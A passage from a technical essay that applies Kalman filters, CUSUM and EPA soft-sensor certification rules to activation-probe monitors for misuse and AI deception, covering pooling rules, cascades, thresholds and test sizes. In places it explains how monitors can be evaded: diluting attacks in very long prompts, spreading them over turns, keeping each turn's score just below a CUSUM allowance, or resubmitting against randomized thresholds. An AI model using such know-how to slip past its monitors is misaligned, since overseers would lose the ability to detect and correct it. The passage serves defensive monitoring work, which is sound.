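The difference y − m⁻ is the innovation, and the gain K is the fraction of it that the filter accepts.

Suppose the predicted level is 2 with variance 4, and a reading of 3 arrives with variance 1. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 2.8 and the new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. The estimate is closer to the reading because the reading is more reliable, and it is more accurate than either the prediction or the reading alone. If the level then wanders with Q = 1 (and a = 1), the variance grows to 1.8 before the next reading, and the next gain is 1.8 / 2.8, or about 0.64.

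*Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) notes that the filter has the smallest possible mean squared error if the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. For this to hold, the engineer's values for a, Q and R must also be correct.

### Confident and wrong

The reading y appears in the formula for m but not in those for K and P, so an engineer could calculate every future variance P before taking any readings. P is the error the filter would have if its model were correct, and nothing in the formulas compares it with the filter's actual error.

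Suppose the engineer believes the level is constant and sets Q = 0, with R = 1 and no prior knowledge. The gain at the nth reading is then 1/n, and the estimate is the plain average of all the readings so far. In fact, ageing catalyst raises the level by 0.1 every minute. After 100 minutes the true level is 10, but the average is only about 5. The filter's stated variance is 1/100, which means a typical error of 0.1, but the actual error is about 5, or 50 times as large. The error keeps growing because the shrinking gain gives each new reading less weight, a problem engineers call divergence.

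A filter that has the right equations can also do badly if it only approximates them. Liu, Walker and Jain (2026), in *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, compared filters on simulated physical systems. The extended Kalman filter replaces curved equations with straight lines around the current estimate. On an object falling through the atmosphere, its typical error was 5.29, compared with 0.63 for another type of Kalman filter that used the same equations. But on a drone, its error was 0.29, compared with 5.70 for the best neural network, which learned from data alone.

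Engineers can use the innovations to detect divergence without any reference measurements. If the model is correct, the innovations have variance S = P⁻ + R, so the size test checks whether the ratio (y − m⁻)² / S averages about 1. In the worked example, the innovation is 1 and S is 5, so the ratio is 0.2, which is unremarkable. A reading of 9 would give 49/5 = 9.8, and a correct model produces a ratio above 3.84 only about once in 20 readings.

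The whiteness test checks whether the innovations are unrelated to one another. If one innovation helps predict the next, the filter has left some information in the readings unused. With 100 innovations, a correlation between neighbouring innovations beyond about ±0.2 is suspicious. The filter that assumed a constant level fails both tests, because by minute 100 its ratio averages about 26 and nearly all its innovations are positive.

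Engineers need to test both the whiteness and the size of the innovations. If they set Q, R and the starting variance to twice their correct values, the gain and the estimates don't change. The innovations remain white, but the size ratio averages 0.5 instead of 1, which shows that the filter is more accurate than its computed variance implies.

Neither test can find an error that all the readings share. If a thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, the filter settles on an estimate 2 degrees too high, and the innovations look normal. A probe that reacts to the topic of a conversation instead of its intent could also pass both tests.

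### Averages of token scores as Kalman filters

The simplest assumption about a changing property is that it wanders at random, with a = 1. The variance then settles down, because each update removes KP⁻ and each prediction adds Q. Setting these equal gives KP⁻ = Q, and rearranging the formula for the gain gives P⁻ = KR / (1 − K). Together they imply

Q/R = K² / (1 − K)

With a constant gain, the update becomes

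m(t) = Ky(t) + (1 − K)m(t − 1)

An exponential moving average gives each older score less weight than the one after it. Anthropic's researchers applied one to probe scores with a weight of 0.5 on the newest score, and Kramár and colleagues used the same weight in their tests on Gemini. This weight suits a property whose random steps have half the variance of the noise in the scores (Q/R = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5). It gives the average a very short memory, with the latest three tokens carrying 87.5 per cent of the total weight. A weight of 0.1 suits a property for which Q is only about 1 per cent of R, and the latest 22 tokens then carry 90 per cent of the total.

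Averaging all the scores equally is equivalent to using the filter with Q = 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the last token's score moves the average by about a millionth of the difference between them. A brief attack at the end of such a prompt therefore barely changes the average, which is the same problem as with the rising impurity level.

An attention probe, with its learned token weights, is a related case. Kramár and colleagues show that it can update its average one token at a time:

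A(n+1) = A(n) + β(n+1)[v(n+1) − A(n)]

Here v is the new token's value and β is its weight divided by the total weight so far. This update has the same form as the Kalman update, but the gain depends on the token's content instead of on assumed variances. If all tokens have equal weight, β is 1/(n+1) and the probe computes a plain average. Since the total weight never shrinks, a token that follows 900,000 ordinary ones needs about 900,000 times the weight of an ordinary token to make up half of the average.

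### Pooling on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules in their cyberattack tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on 3,175 prompts, almost all short, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in their accelerators' memory.

The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. Cybersecurity experts wrote or labelled short attacks and harmless security questions that resemble them. To make long prompts, the researchers combined a short request with whole code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used synthetic conversations that become malicious over several turns, and similar ones that never do. The researchers also applied published jailbreaks to the short attacks, and had Gemini 2.5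 Pro disguise attacks as parts of a story.

Each probe's threshold was chosen on separate validation data, which again contained no long prompts. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

| How the classifier combines tokens | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, several turns | False alarms, several turns |
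|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

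The moving average detects long attacks whose signal is diluted in whole-prompt averages, because the probe's score is the highest value the moving average reaches anywhere in the prompt. But it flags 13.6 per cent of harmless long prompts, and its total weighted error is higher than the plain average's (8.6 per cent against 6.2 per cent).

Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with 10-token windows for further work. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens and outputs the highest. Converted to counts, the percentages show that the selected probe missed seven of 231 long attacks and the moving average missed four, a difference that could be chance. The difference in false alarms is much clearer, as the selected probe flagged 10 of 812 harmless long prompts and the moving average flagged 110.

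Different thresholds complicate this comparison. The researchers also tried a weighting that penalised false alarms more heavily. With that weighting, the moving average missed 4.8 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 4.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts. A probe trained with 10-token windows but run with the highest-scoring single tokens also missed 4.8 per cent of the attacks, but flagged only 0.5 per cent of the harmless prompts, about an eighth as many. The pooling rule may not explain the whole difference, since the attention probes also pass each token through a small neural network.

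Taking a maximum raises false alarms because every extra reading is another chance to cross the threshold. If each of n independent readings has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per reading becomes 40 per cent over ten readings and 64 per cent over 20. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, about 59 per cent of harmless 900,000-token prompts would still set off an alarm. This problem would barely show up in a validation set of short prompts. Averaging scores within a window before taking the maximum helps because it reduces the effect of isolated high scores.

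Windows of 10 tokens work less well when the evidence is spread out. The selected probe missed 26.3 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5 per cent of those disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 13.5 and 20.7 per cent respectively.

Adding long prompts to the training data can replace a better pooling rule. An ordinary attention probe trained this way missed 1.3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe, and both designs they kept for testing took a maximum over tokens. The maximum seems to matter mainly for long prompts. On ordinary classification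 datasets, with Gemma 2 9B, the plain attention probe did slightly better than the one with windows (median AUROC 0.983 against 0.979).

### Adding a language model as a second reading

A probe's score is least informative near its threshold, so Kramár and colleagues combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe's score alone determines the classification when it is below the lower threshold or above the upper one. Otherwise, the language model classifies the prompt.

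With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best setting sent only a small share of prompts to Flash (the paper gives 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another). Sending more made the results worse, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash misclassifies. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage at every cost.

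In a Kalman filter, two readings with variance 1 and independent errors combine into an estimate with variance 0.5. If both readings always have the same error, the variance stays at 1. A cascade similarly depends on the probe and the language model making different mistakes. It also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model.

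An operator with a fixed budget could switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to get an intermediate cost. Kramár and colleagues advise caution about doing this in a defence against misuse, because an attacker could resubmit the same prompt until it got through. The setting with the lowest error doesn't need randomness.

### Why neighbouring scores add little

Averaging 100 readings cuts the typical error to a tenth only if their errors are independent. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, and the model computes each token's activations partly from those of the tokens before it. So if a probe's reading is wrong at one token, it is likely to be wrong at the next.

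Suppose the correlation between the errors of neighbouring scores is ρ, and the correlation at a distance of k tokens is ρᵏ. For a long run, n scores are then worth about

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.9, this is 100 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5. The typical error of the average is therefore about 0.44 times that of a single score. A filter that assumes independent errors would state 0.1, which is less than a quarter of the true figure.

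Readings from neighbouring tokens can be highly correlated. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) built detectors for when a model's answer begins to include made-up claims. On answers without such claims, the best detector's scores had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens, and about 22 tokens gave as much information as one independent reading. A 120-token answer was therefore equivalent to only five or six independent readings. The detectors used features of the text and the model's word probabilities, so the figures for activation probes may differ.

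Correlation between tokens lowers the false-alarm rate when readings are combined by taking their maximum. Neighbouring tokens tend to cross the threshold together, so a long prompt has fewer separate chances of a false alarm than its length suggests. For n tokens with a false-alarm rate of p each, the formula for independent readings, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, therefore overestimates the overall rate.

Double counting is easiest to see in a filter with only two states. Suppose a monitor gives a 20 per cent chance that a model's reasoning is going wrong, which is odds of 1 to 4. The next score is six times as likely when the reasoning is going wrong, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the chance rises to 60 per cent. If the following token gives the same score, the filter multiplies the odds by six again and the chance rises to 90 per cent. But if the second score only repeats the information in the first,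 the chance should have stayed at 60 per cent.

Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested a filter of this kind. While a model is still working on a mathematics problem, the filter estimates whether the final answer will be correct. At each step it predicts how likely the reasoning is to have switched between a reliable and an unreliable state, then multiplies the odds by the evidence from the latest observation. The observations were scores such as a probe's output, clusters of activation vectors, or phrases such as self-corrections. Song and colleagues call their statistical model misspecified because successive observations are highly correlated.

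The Brier score measures the quality of probabilities as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Using scores alone, the filter had a better Brier score than a moving average in all nine of the main comparisons, including a reduction of 0.156 on the hardest problems in one set. But it ranked correct and incorrect solutions better than the strongest simple baseline in only one of the nine, by 0.017 in AUROC. On the same hard problems, clusters of activations improved the AUROC by 0.062 and phrases in the text improved it by 0.110. The filter therefore mostly helped by turning scores into better probabilities, and improving the ranking required evidence other than the scores.

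A developer can check a moving average by applying the whiteness test to logged scores, without any labels. If the innovations are positively correlated, the scores change more slowly than the chosen weight implies. But the test can't distinguish a slowly changing property from slowly changing noise, so the developer needs labelled examples to tell which is the cause. If it is noise, raising the weight would make the innovations whiter but the estimate worse.

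### CUSUM for small, lasting changes

An attacker may spread a harmful request over many turns so that no single turn looks alarming. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect such a small but lasting rise. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for continuous inspection. It keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + y(t) − k)

The allowance k lies above the usual score, so the total stays near zero in normal conditions. When scores remain above k, the total climbs, and the monitor raises an alarm once it reaches a limit h. Here is an invented example with k = 0.5 and h = 2:

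| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual attack, score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gradual attack, total S | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmless conversation, score | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmless conversation, total S | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The attack sets off the alarm at turn 6. A rule based on the highest score would have ranked the harmless conversation as more suspicious because of its spike at turn 2. Fifty quiet turns at the start would dilute an average but leave the total at zero, so they wouldn't delay the alarm.

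If the engineer knows how likely each reading is before and after the change, the best increment is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. CUSUM then has the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms, at least when false alarms are rare. With an average of γ readings between false alarms, the delay is at least about

ln γ / D

where D is the average evidence per reading after the change. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for the features in his study, which for γ = 100 gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens.

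Real detectors were much slower. Itkin tested them on 2,700 answers, of which 943 contained made-up claims. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a linear classifier that scored each token separately took 30.8 tokens to react to the changes it caught. A nonlinear classifier took 17.9, and a recurrent network with CUSUM took 11.5. Of the total improvement of 19.3 tokens, 12.9 came from the nonlinear score and 4.5 from accumulation, and the remaining 1.9 were within the noise.

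The recurrent network with CUSUM also caught only 24 per cent of the changes, against 31 per cent for the linear classifier and 40 per cent for the nonlinear one. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. One false alarm per 100 tokens is a generous allowance, since the answers were only about 120 tokens long. If activation probes behave similarly, developers would gain more from improving the score for each token than from adding the scores up in a better way.

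Several monitors for attacks use CUSUM. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to whole conversations. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and accumulates the differences. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it within a single prompt to detect a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about each token, which can indicate that an optimiser has added an attack string.

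If k equals the average harmless score, as in these two designs, even the smallest lasting rise in scores will eventually set off the alarm. But so will a long enough harmless conversation, because its total behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero and tends to grow with the square root of the conversation's length. If k is higher, the total for a harmless conversation keeps returning to zero, but an attacker who keeps every turn's score just below k is never caught.

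### What could predict the next reading

A column's mass and energy balance equations can supply the filter's predictions. Developers of AI monitors have no such equations, so they have to assume or learn how the hidden property changes.

When combining readings from activations, developers have most often assumed that the hidden property wanders randomly, which is the assumption behind a moving average. Besides the Gemini probes, *AERIC* (2026) uses this assumption in a monitor for harmful dialogue, which smooths scores computed from the model's activations as the model writes. The assumption suits a conversation that changes subject gradually better than one in which a harmful request suddenly appears.

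A two-state Markov chain describes sudden changes better. Itkin fitted one to human labels of made-up claims. After an accurate token, the next one began a made-up passage about 0.4 per cent of the time. After a made-up token, the next one was also made up 90.7 per cent of the time, so such passages lasted about 11 tokens on average. Making the chain depend on more than one previous token improved the fit by less than 0.35 per cent per extra token, so these two probabilities were enough to describe this property. Deception or harmful intent could last for a whole conversation and would need separate estimates.

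Developers can learn a chain with more states for agents, which act over many steps. *ProbGuard* (2025) builds such a chain from records of an agent's past runs, estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls too low. Its tests covered autonomous driving and agents that act in a physical environment. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), which like *ProbGuard* does not read activations, runs an extended Kalman filter on an agent's health score to estimate how far the agent has degraded and how fast it is degrading. A filter that also tracked the rate of change could have followed the rising impurity level.

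*From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (Kiruluta, 2026) applies a Kalman filter inside the language model itself, treating the model's activations as an uncertain state. After each token, a Kalman update corrects the activations using the innovation, which is the difference between the token that appeared and the probabilities the model had predicted. Kiruluta proposes this for training models and improving their text, not for monitoring them. An operator has little need for such a filter to estimate activations, because the software records them almost exactly. When measurement noise is zero (R = 0), the gain is 1 and the filter returns the reading unchanged.

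Shaj and colleagues built a layer for language models that runs Kalman filters in parallel and keeps a variance for each stored value. Models built with it needed fewer layers than standard designs to solve a task of tracking a sequence of rearrangements. This too is a model design rather than a monitor. The variances describe the layer's own stored values, so a low variance doesn't mean the model is certain about a user's intent.

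An ordinary transformer may already do some filtering. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. One process had three hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each state, updating all three after every symbol, much as a Kalman filter updates its estimate. These three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers found that a linear formula applied to the activations reproduced this fractal, although they had trained the transformer only to predict the next symbol.

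If large language models do the same for a user's intent, the activations at the latest token already combine the evidence from the whole conversation, and adding a filter would count much of that evidence twice. This is still speculative, because the experiments used tiny models and processes whose hidden states the researchers knew. Inferring what a user wants also helps a model predict the text, but it's less clear that a model would represent its own deception in this way. The researchers did not test belief states as monitors.

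Developers can use logged probabilities to check whether smoothing would improve a probe's output. Suppose the user's intent stays the same throughout a conversation, and the probe gives a well-calibrated probability of harm based on everything said so far. The next change in that probability must then average zero, whatever the earlier changes were, because a predictable rise or fall would mean that the current probability didn't reflect all the evidence. If the logged probabilities tend to fall back after they rise, part of the rise was noise, and smoothing should help. Without this pattern, smoothing would only delay the alarm.

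## Setting the threshold and certifying the monitor before use

After deciding how to combine a probe's scores, a developer still has to choose the threshold and show that the monitor works at that setting. Plant engineers have a detailed public example of how to do this, because US law lets some factories use a soft sensor in place of a gas analyser.

### Performance Specification 16

Factories with an emission limit often measure their exhaust with a continuous gas analyser. A predictive emission monitoring system is a soft sensor that instead estimates the concentration of a pollutant, such as nitrogen oxides, from process readings. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let some plants use these systems before it issued a common test for them in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009). The current text is in *Appendix B to Part 60* of the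 online federal regulations (eCFR).

The plant operator must finish training the model before certification begins. The operator also names the model's inputs, normally at least three, and declares a minimum and maximum for each. These ranges are the operating envelope, and the operator has to support them with development data, vendor information or engineering calculations. If the operator can't support them, the envelope shrinks to the ranges the inputs covered during the certification test. If the plant later runs outside the envelope, the estimates from that period don't count as evidence that it is meeting its limit. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023), a standalone copy of the rule, defines a sensor as "defective" while its reading is outside the envelope, even if the sensor works properly.

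Technicians then compare the soft sensor with a prescribed reference method at three loads. The low load is between the minimum safe level and 50 per cent of the maximum, the high load is above 80 per cent of the maximum, and the mid load is between the two. A system used only to report when emissions exceed a limit needs three runs at each load, or nine in total. One used to show continual compliance needs nine at each load, or 27 in total. The operator may do extra runs and leave a few out of the calculation, but must report the omitted runs too.

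The main result is the relative accuracy:

RA = (|d̄| + |cc|) / RM × 100

cc = t × S / √n

Here d̄ is the average difference between the soft sensor and the reference method, RM is the average reference measurement, S is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of runs. The value of t comes from a statistical table and falls as n rises.

Suppose that over nine runs the reference method averages 150 parts per million (ppm), the average difference is 6 ppm, and S is 9 ppm. For nine runs t is 2.306, so cc is 6.9 ppm and the relative accuracy is (6 + 6.9) / 150, or 8.6 per cent. With only three runs, t would be 4.303, cc 22.4 ppm and the relative accuracy 18.9 per cent. Because the formula adds cc, the uncertainty term, to the average difference, an operator can't make a system look better by testing it less.

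The relative accuracy must not exceed 10 per cent for concentrations above 100 ppm, or 20 per cent between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the average difference must not exceed 2 ppm. EPA added the looser limits after commenters pointed out that errors in the reference method matter much more at low concentrations. Others objected that gas analysers had to meet only a 20 per cent limit. EPA replied that this limit dated from the 1970s, and that an overwhelming majority of the soft sensors for which it had data could meet the 10 per cent limit.

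Systems for continual compliance must also go through three statistical tests.

| Test | Data | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Bias test | Runs at the mid load | If d̄ is larger than cc, the operator applies a correction factor to later estimates |
| F-test | Runs at each load separately | The estimates must not vary significantly more than the reference measurements (with nine runs, their variance may be up to about 3.4 times as large) |
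| Correlation | All loads together | The correlation r must be at least 0.8 |

In the example, the average difference of 6 ppm is smaller than cc, so it could be due to chance. If S were 6 instead of 9, cc would be only 4.6. The relative accuracy would improve to 7.1 per cent, but the operator would have to correct the bias because the average difference would exceed cc.

The tests partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A soft sensor stuck at one value would pass the F-test because its estimates don't vary, but it would fail the correlation test. One that gave a fixed estimate for each load might pass the correlation test without following any changes within a load.

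Even 27 runs are few compared with what market-based emission programmes require of monitors. eCFR's *Subpart E—Alternative Monitoring Systems* requires paired hourly readings for at least 90 per cent of 720 operating hours, or 648 pairs. It also lets operators adjust the variance when readings from neighbouring hours are correlated, as neighbouring token scores are. EPA considered such a long comparison too expensive to be practical for the plants under Performance Specification 16.

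### Testing outside normal operation

A certification test covers normal operation, but engineers can also test what happens when something goes wrong. *Parametric Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS)* (2001), a guideline from the EPA-sponsored Greenhouse Gas Technology Center, describes how. It draws on tests of a soft sensor for a 6,000-horsepower gas engine that drove a pipeline compressor.

The engineers first made 12 comparisons at four combinations of speed and load. In the guideline's example results, the relative accuracy for nitrogen oxides was 11.1 per cent, which met the 20 per cent limit then in use but would fail the later 10 per cent limit. The engineers then deliberately set the engine's efficiency, ignition timing, air temperature and air pressure too high and too low at three combinations of speed and torque, in 24 tests. They also simulated failed sensors.

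Some of these faults made the estimates much less accurate. The nitrogen oxide estimates were affected most, mainly when the engine's efficiency changed. The soft sensor's designers had installed duplicate sensors to guard against some sensor failures. If one of a pair failed, the system used whichever reading gave the higher estimate of nitrogen oxides, so a fault was more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a violation.

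### Checks after certification

EPA also requires the operator to check every input sensor for faults each day. Each quarter, technicians must make at least three 30-minute comparisons with a portable analyser or the reference method. Once a year, a test of at least nine runs at the normal load replaces that quarter's comparisons. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023) confirms that the quarterly comparisons needn't cover all three loads.

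Some commenters wanted EPA to drop the quarterly checks, and one argued that these systems were inherently reliable. EPA replied that it knew of no data showing that the systems stay accurate over long periods. But it agreed that if a system passes every quarterly check for a year and then the next yearly test, it can have a single mid-year check in the second year.

The operator must recertify the system if it fails a quarterly or yearly check, or if a change to the plant could significantly alter emissions. The rule's examples include an ageing turbine, a modified process and new emission controls. An operator who certified a system at 80 to 100 per cent of the plant's range and wants to run at 50 per cent must also repeat the tests. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days after the failure or change, whichever comes first. An operator who replaces an important sensor must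 run a new accuracy test if the replacement gives a different output.

### Equivalent tests for an activation monitor

Most of these requirements have a rough equivalent for activation monitors. The pairings below are inferences from plant practice, not established tests.

| Requirement for the soft sensor | Equivalent for the monitor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finish training before the test | Freeze the probe, layer, pooling rule and threshold | None |
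| Operating envelope | List the model version, languages, formats and lengths covered, and check the range of the activations | Nobody can list all possible inputs |
| Three loads | Pass separately on, say, short, long and multi-turn conversations | No single variable orders conversations as load orders a plant's operation |
| Relative accuracy | Upper confidence limits on false alarms and misses | Yes-or-no results require many more cases |
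| Bias test | Compare the average predicted probability of harm with the share of harmful labels | The scores have to be probabilities |
| F-test | Compare how much scores and readers' ratings vary when someone rewords the same request | Scores and ratings need a common scale |
| Correlation of 0.8 | AUROC over all test sets | It doesn't depend on the threshold |
| Daily sensor check | Rerun stored conversations and compare their scores | It can't detect new kinds of traffic |
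| Quarterly and yearly tests | Label new samples of traffic | Traffic can change within days |

The operating envelope is the hardest to translate. An engineer can write down a minimum and maximum for the load, the fuel flow and a few temperatures, but this wouldn't work for 4,000 activations. If each range covered 99.9 per cent of ordinary values and the activations were independent, only about 2 per cent of ordinary inputs (0.999^4000) would have every activation in range. Real activations are correlated, so the share would be higher, but separate ranges would still miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Summary distances such as T² and SPE address both problems, but an input within their limits can still be of a kind that nobody tested.

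A plant operator also controls the load and can keep the plant inside its envelope, but a language model's inputs are chosen by its users, some of whom look for inputs the monitor can't handle. A developer can at least copy the engine tests by deliberately testing the monitor outside the envelope, for instance by translating test attacks into a language the declaration leaves out.

Testing each load separately is easier to copy and matters just as much. If a test set had 95 short attacks for every five in very long prompts, Kramár and colleagues' averaged linear probe would miss about 18 per cent of attacks overall, and nobody could tell from that figure that it hardly ever detects a long one.

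False alarms can also be concentrated in certain groups of cases. In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a comparison monitor that read only text raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of all harmless test cases, but on 14.3 per cent of those involving the messaging tool Slack. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only two false alarms in total, which is a reason to plan for enough cases in each group.

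A high AUROC over all groups can be as misleading as a high correlation over all loads, because the probe may have detected only the topic. Developers can check for this by also calculating the AUROC within each topic.

### Alarms in a million conversations

Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. At its threshold, it detects 70 per cent of harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It then raises 70 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 144 is true.

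In general, if p is the share of harmful conversations, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 70 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 70 | about 100 | 41% |
| 0.001% | 70 | about 10 | 88% |

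The table keeps the detection rate at 70 per cent, but in practice raising the threshold lowers it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, shows how sharp the drop can be. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold set for false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification, but at 1 per cent it detected only 18.9 per cent. If these rates applied to the million conversations, the stricter threshold would halve the false alarms but cut the true ones from 57 to 19, so an even smaller share of alarms would be true.

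Fixing the detection rate first can be just as bad, because the false-positive rate may be high. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes for errors in a model's tool use, with thresholds that caught 90 per cent of the errors. The average false-positive rate was about 34 per cent for models with 70 billion parameters and 50 to 60 per cent for models with about 8 billion.

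A developer can instead start from the number of alarms that reviewers can handle. If they have time for 1,000 alarms per million conversations, and about 70 of those will be true, that leaves room for about 930 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.093 per cent. The developer then scores a large sample of harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the score that 0.093 per cent of them exceed. If the detection rate at that threshold is below 70 per cent, the developer has to accept more misses, hire more reviewers or build a better probe.

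### How many cases a test needs

A perfect result on a small test set is weak evidence that a monitor rarely misses harmful conversations. If a monitor misses a share m of harmful conversations, the chance that it misses none of n independent harmful test cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. With n = 30 and m = 9.5 per cent, this chance is 5 per cent. A monitor that catches all 30 harmful test cases could still have a miss rate of nearly 10 per cent.

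The same formula applies to false alarms on harmless cases:

| Cases tested without an error | Highest error rate still plausible, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The first two rows use the numbers of runs in Performance Specification 16. Nine runs at one load can be enough for a soft sensor because each run measures the size of the error. A yes-or-no result shows only whether there was an error, so the same number of cases provides much less information. One false alarm among 299 harmless cases raises the upper limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

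Harmful cases are much harder to find than harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding 30 harmful ones in a random sample means labelling about 300,000. Labelling only the conversations that set off the alarm would be less work, but developers would never find the harmful ones the monitor missed. They therefore usually write harmful test cases themselves or collect published attacks, and the detection rate they measure applies to attacks like those. Plant operators don't have this problem, because technicians can run the plant at high load and measure what comes out.

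The cases also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten different attacks.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The sample-size formula also gives a simple way to set a threshold. The developer scores 59 harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score sets off the alarm. The false-positive rate can exceed 5 per cent only if none of the 59 scores fell in the top 5 per cent of all harmless scores. The chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5 per cent.

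*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the general rule. To keep the false-positive rate below α with at most a chance δ of being wrong, this method needs at least

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

harmless cases. With more cases, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more harm. With 100 harmless cases, for example, the second-highest score is high enough for a 5 per cent limit, and the fifth-highest for a 10 per cent limit.

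A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this kind of guarantee with one that holds only on average over many possible calibration samples, a method called conformal risk control. If r is the share of the n harmless calibration cases that set off the alarm, the average guarantee requires

nr / (n + 1) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

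With n = 59 and α = 5 per cent, this allows two false alarms in the calibration sample, so the threshold can be the third-highest score. But a developer normally draws only one sample, and with this threshold there is about a 43 per cent chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5 per cent.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on solutions to math problems and on harmful conversations. The scores came from separate models that judged the text rather than from activation probes. Both methods kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits in both tests.

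The guarantee on false alarms did not ensure a high detection rate, which depended on the quality of the scores. On one set of harmful outputs, a model trained for that data caught nearly all of them. On another, a general safety classifier caught fewer than 80 per cent. For the mathematical solutions, the researchers also tried replacing the judge with the probabilities that the solving model gave to its own tokens, which required no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of about 30 per cent, detection fell from more than 90 per cent to about 50 per cent.

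Another bound, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), adds a margin to the false-positive rate that the developer aimed for in the calibration sample:

margin = √[log(2/δ) / 2n]

For 59 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 18 percentage points. Shrinking it to one point would take more than 18,000 cases. The bound holds for every threshold at once, so a developer can try many thresholds on the same sample, but it's too loose for the low false-positive rates that monitors need.

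Developers can also set limits on both kinds of error. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for probes that predict when a robot will fail. For each candidate threshold, its method counts the failures the probe didn't flag in time and the successes it wrongly flagged. The method accepts a threshold only if exact binomial tests support both limits, then picks the accepted threshold that catches the most failures early. If no threshold passes, it doesn't set one.

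### Thresholds fixed before the test

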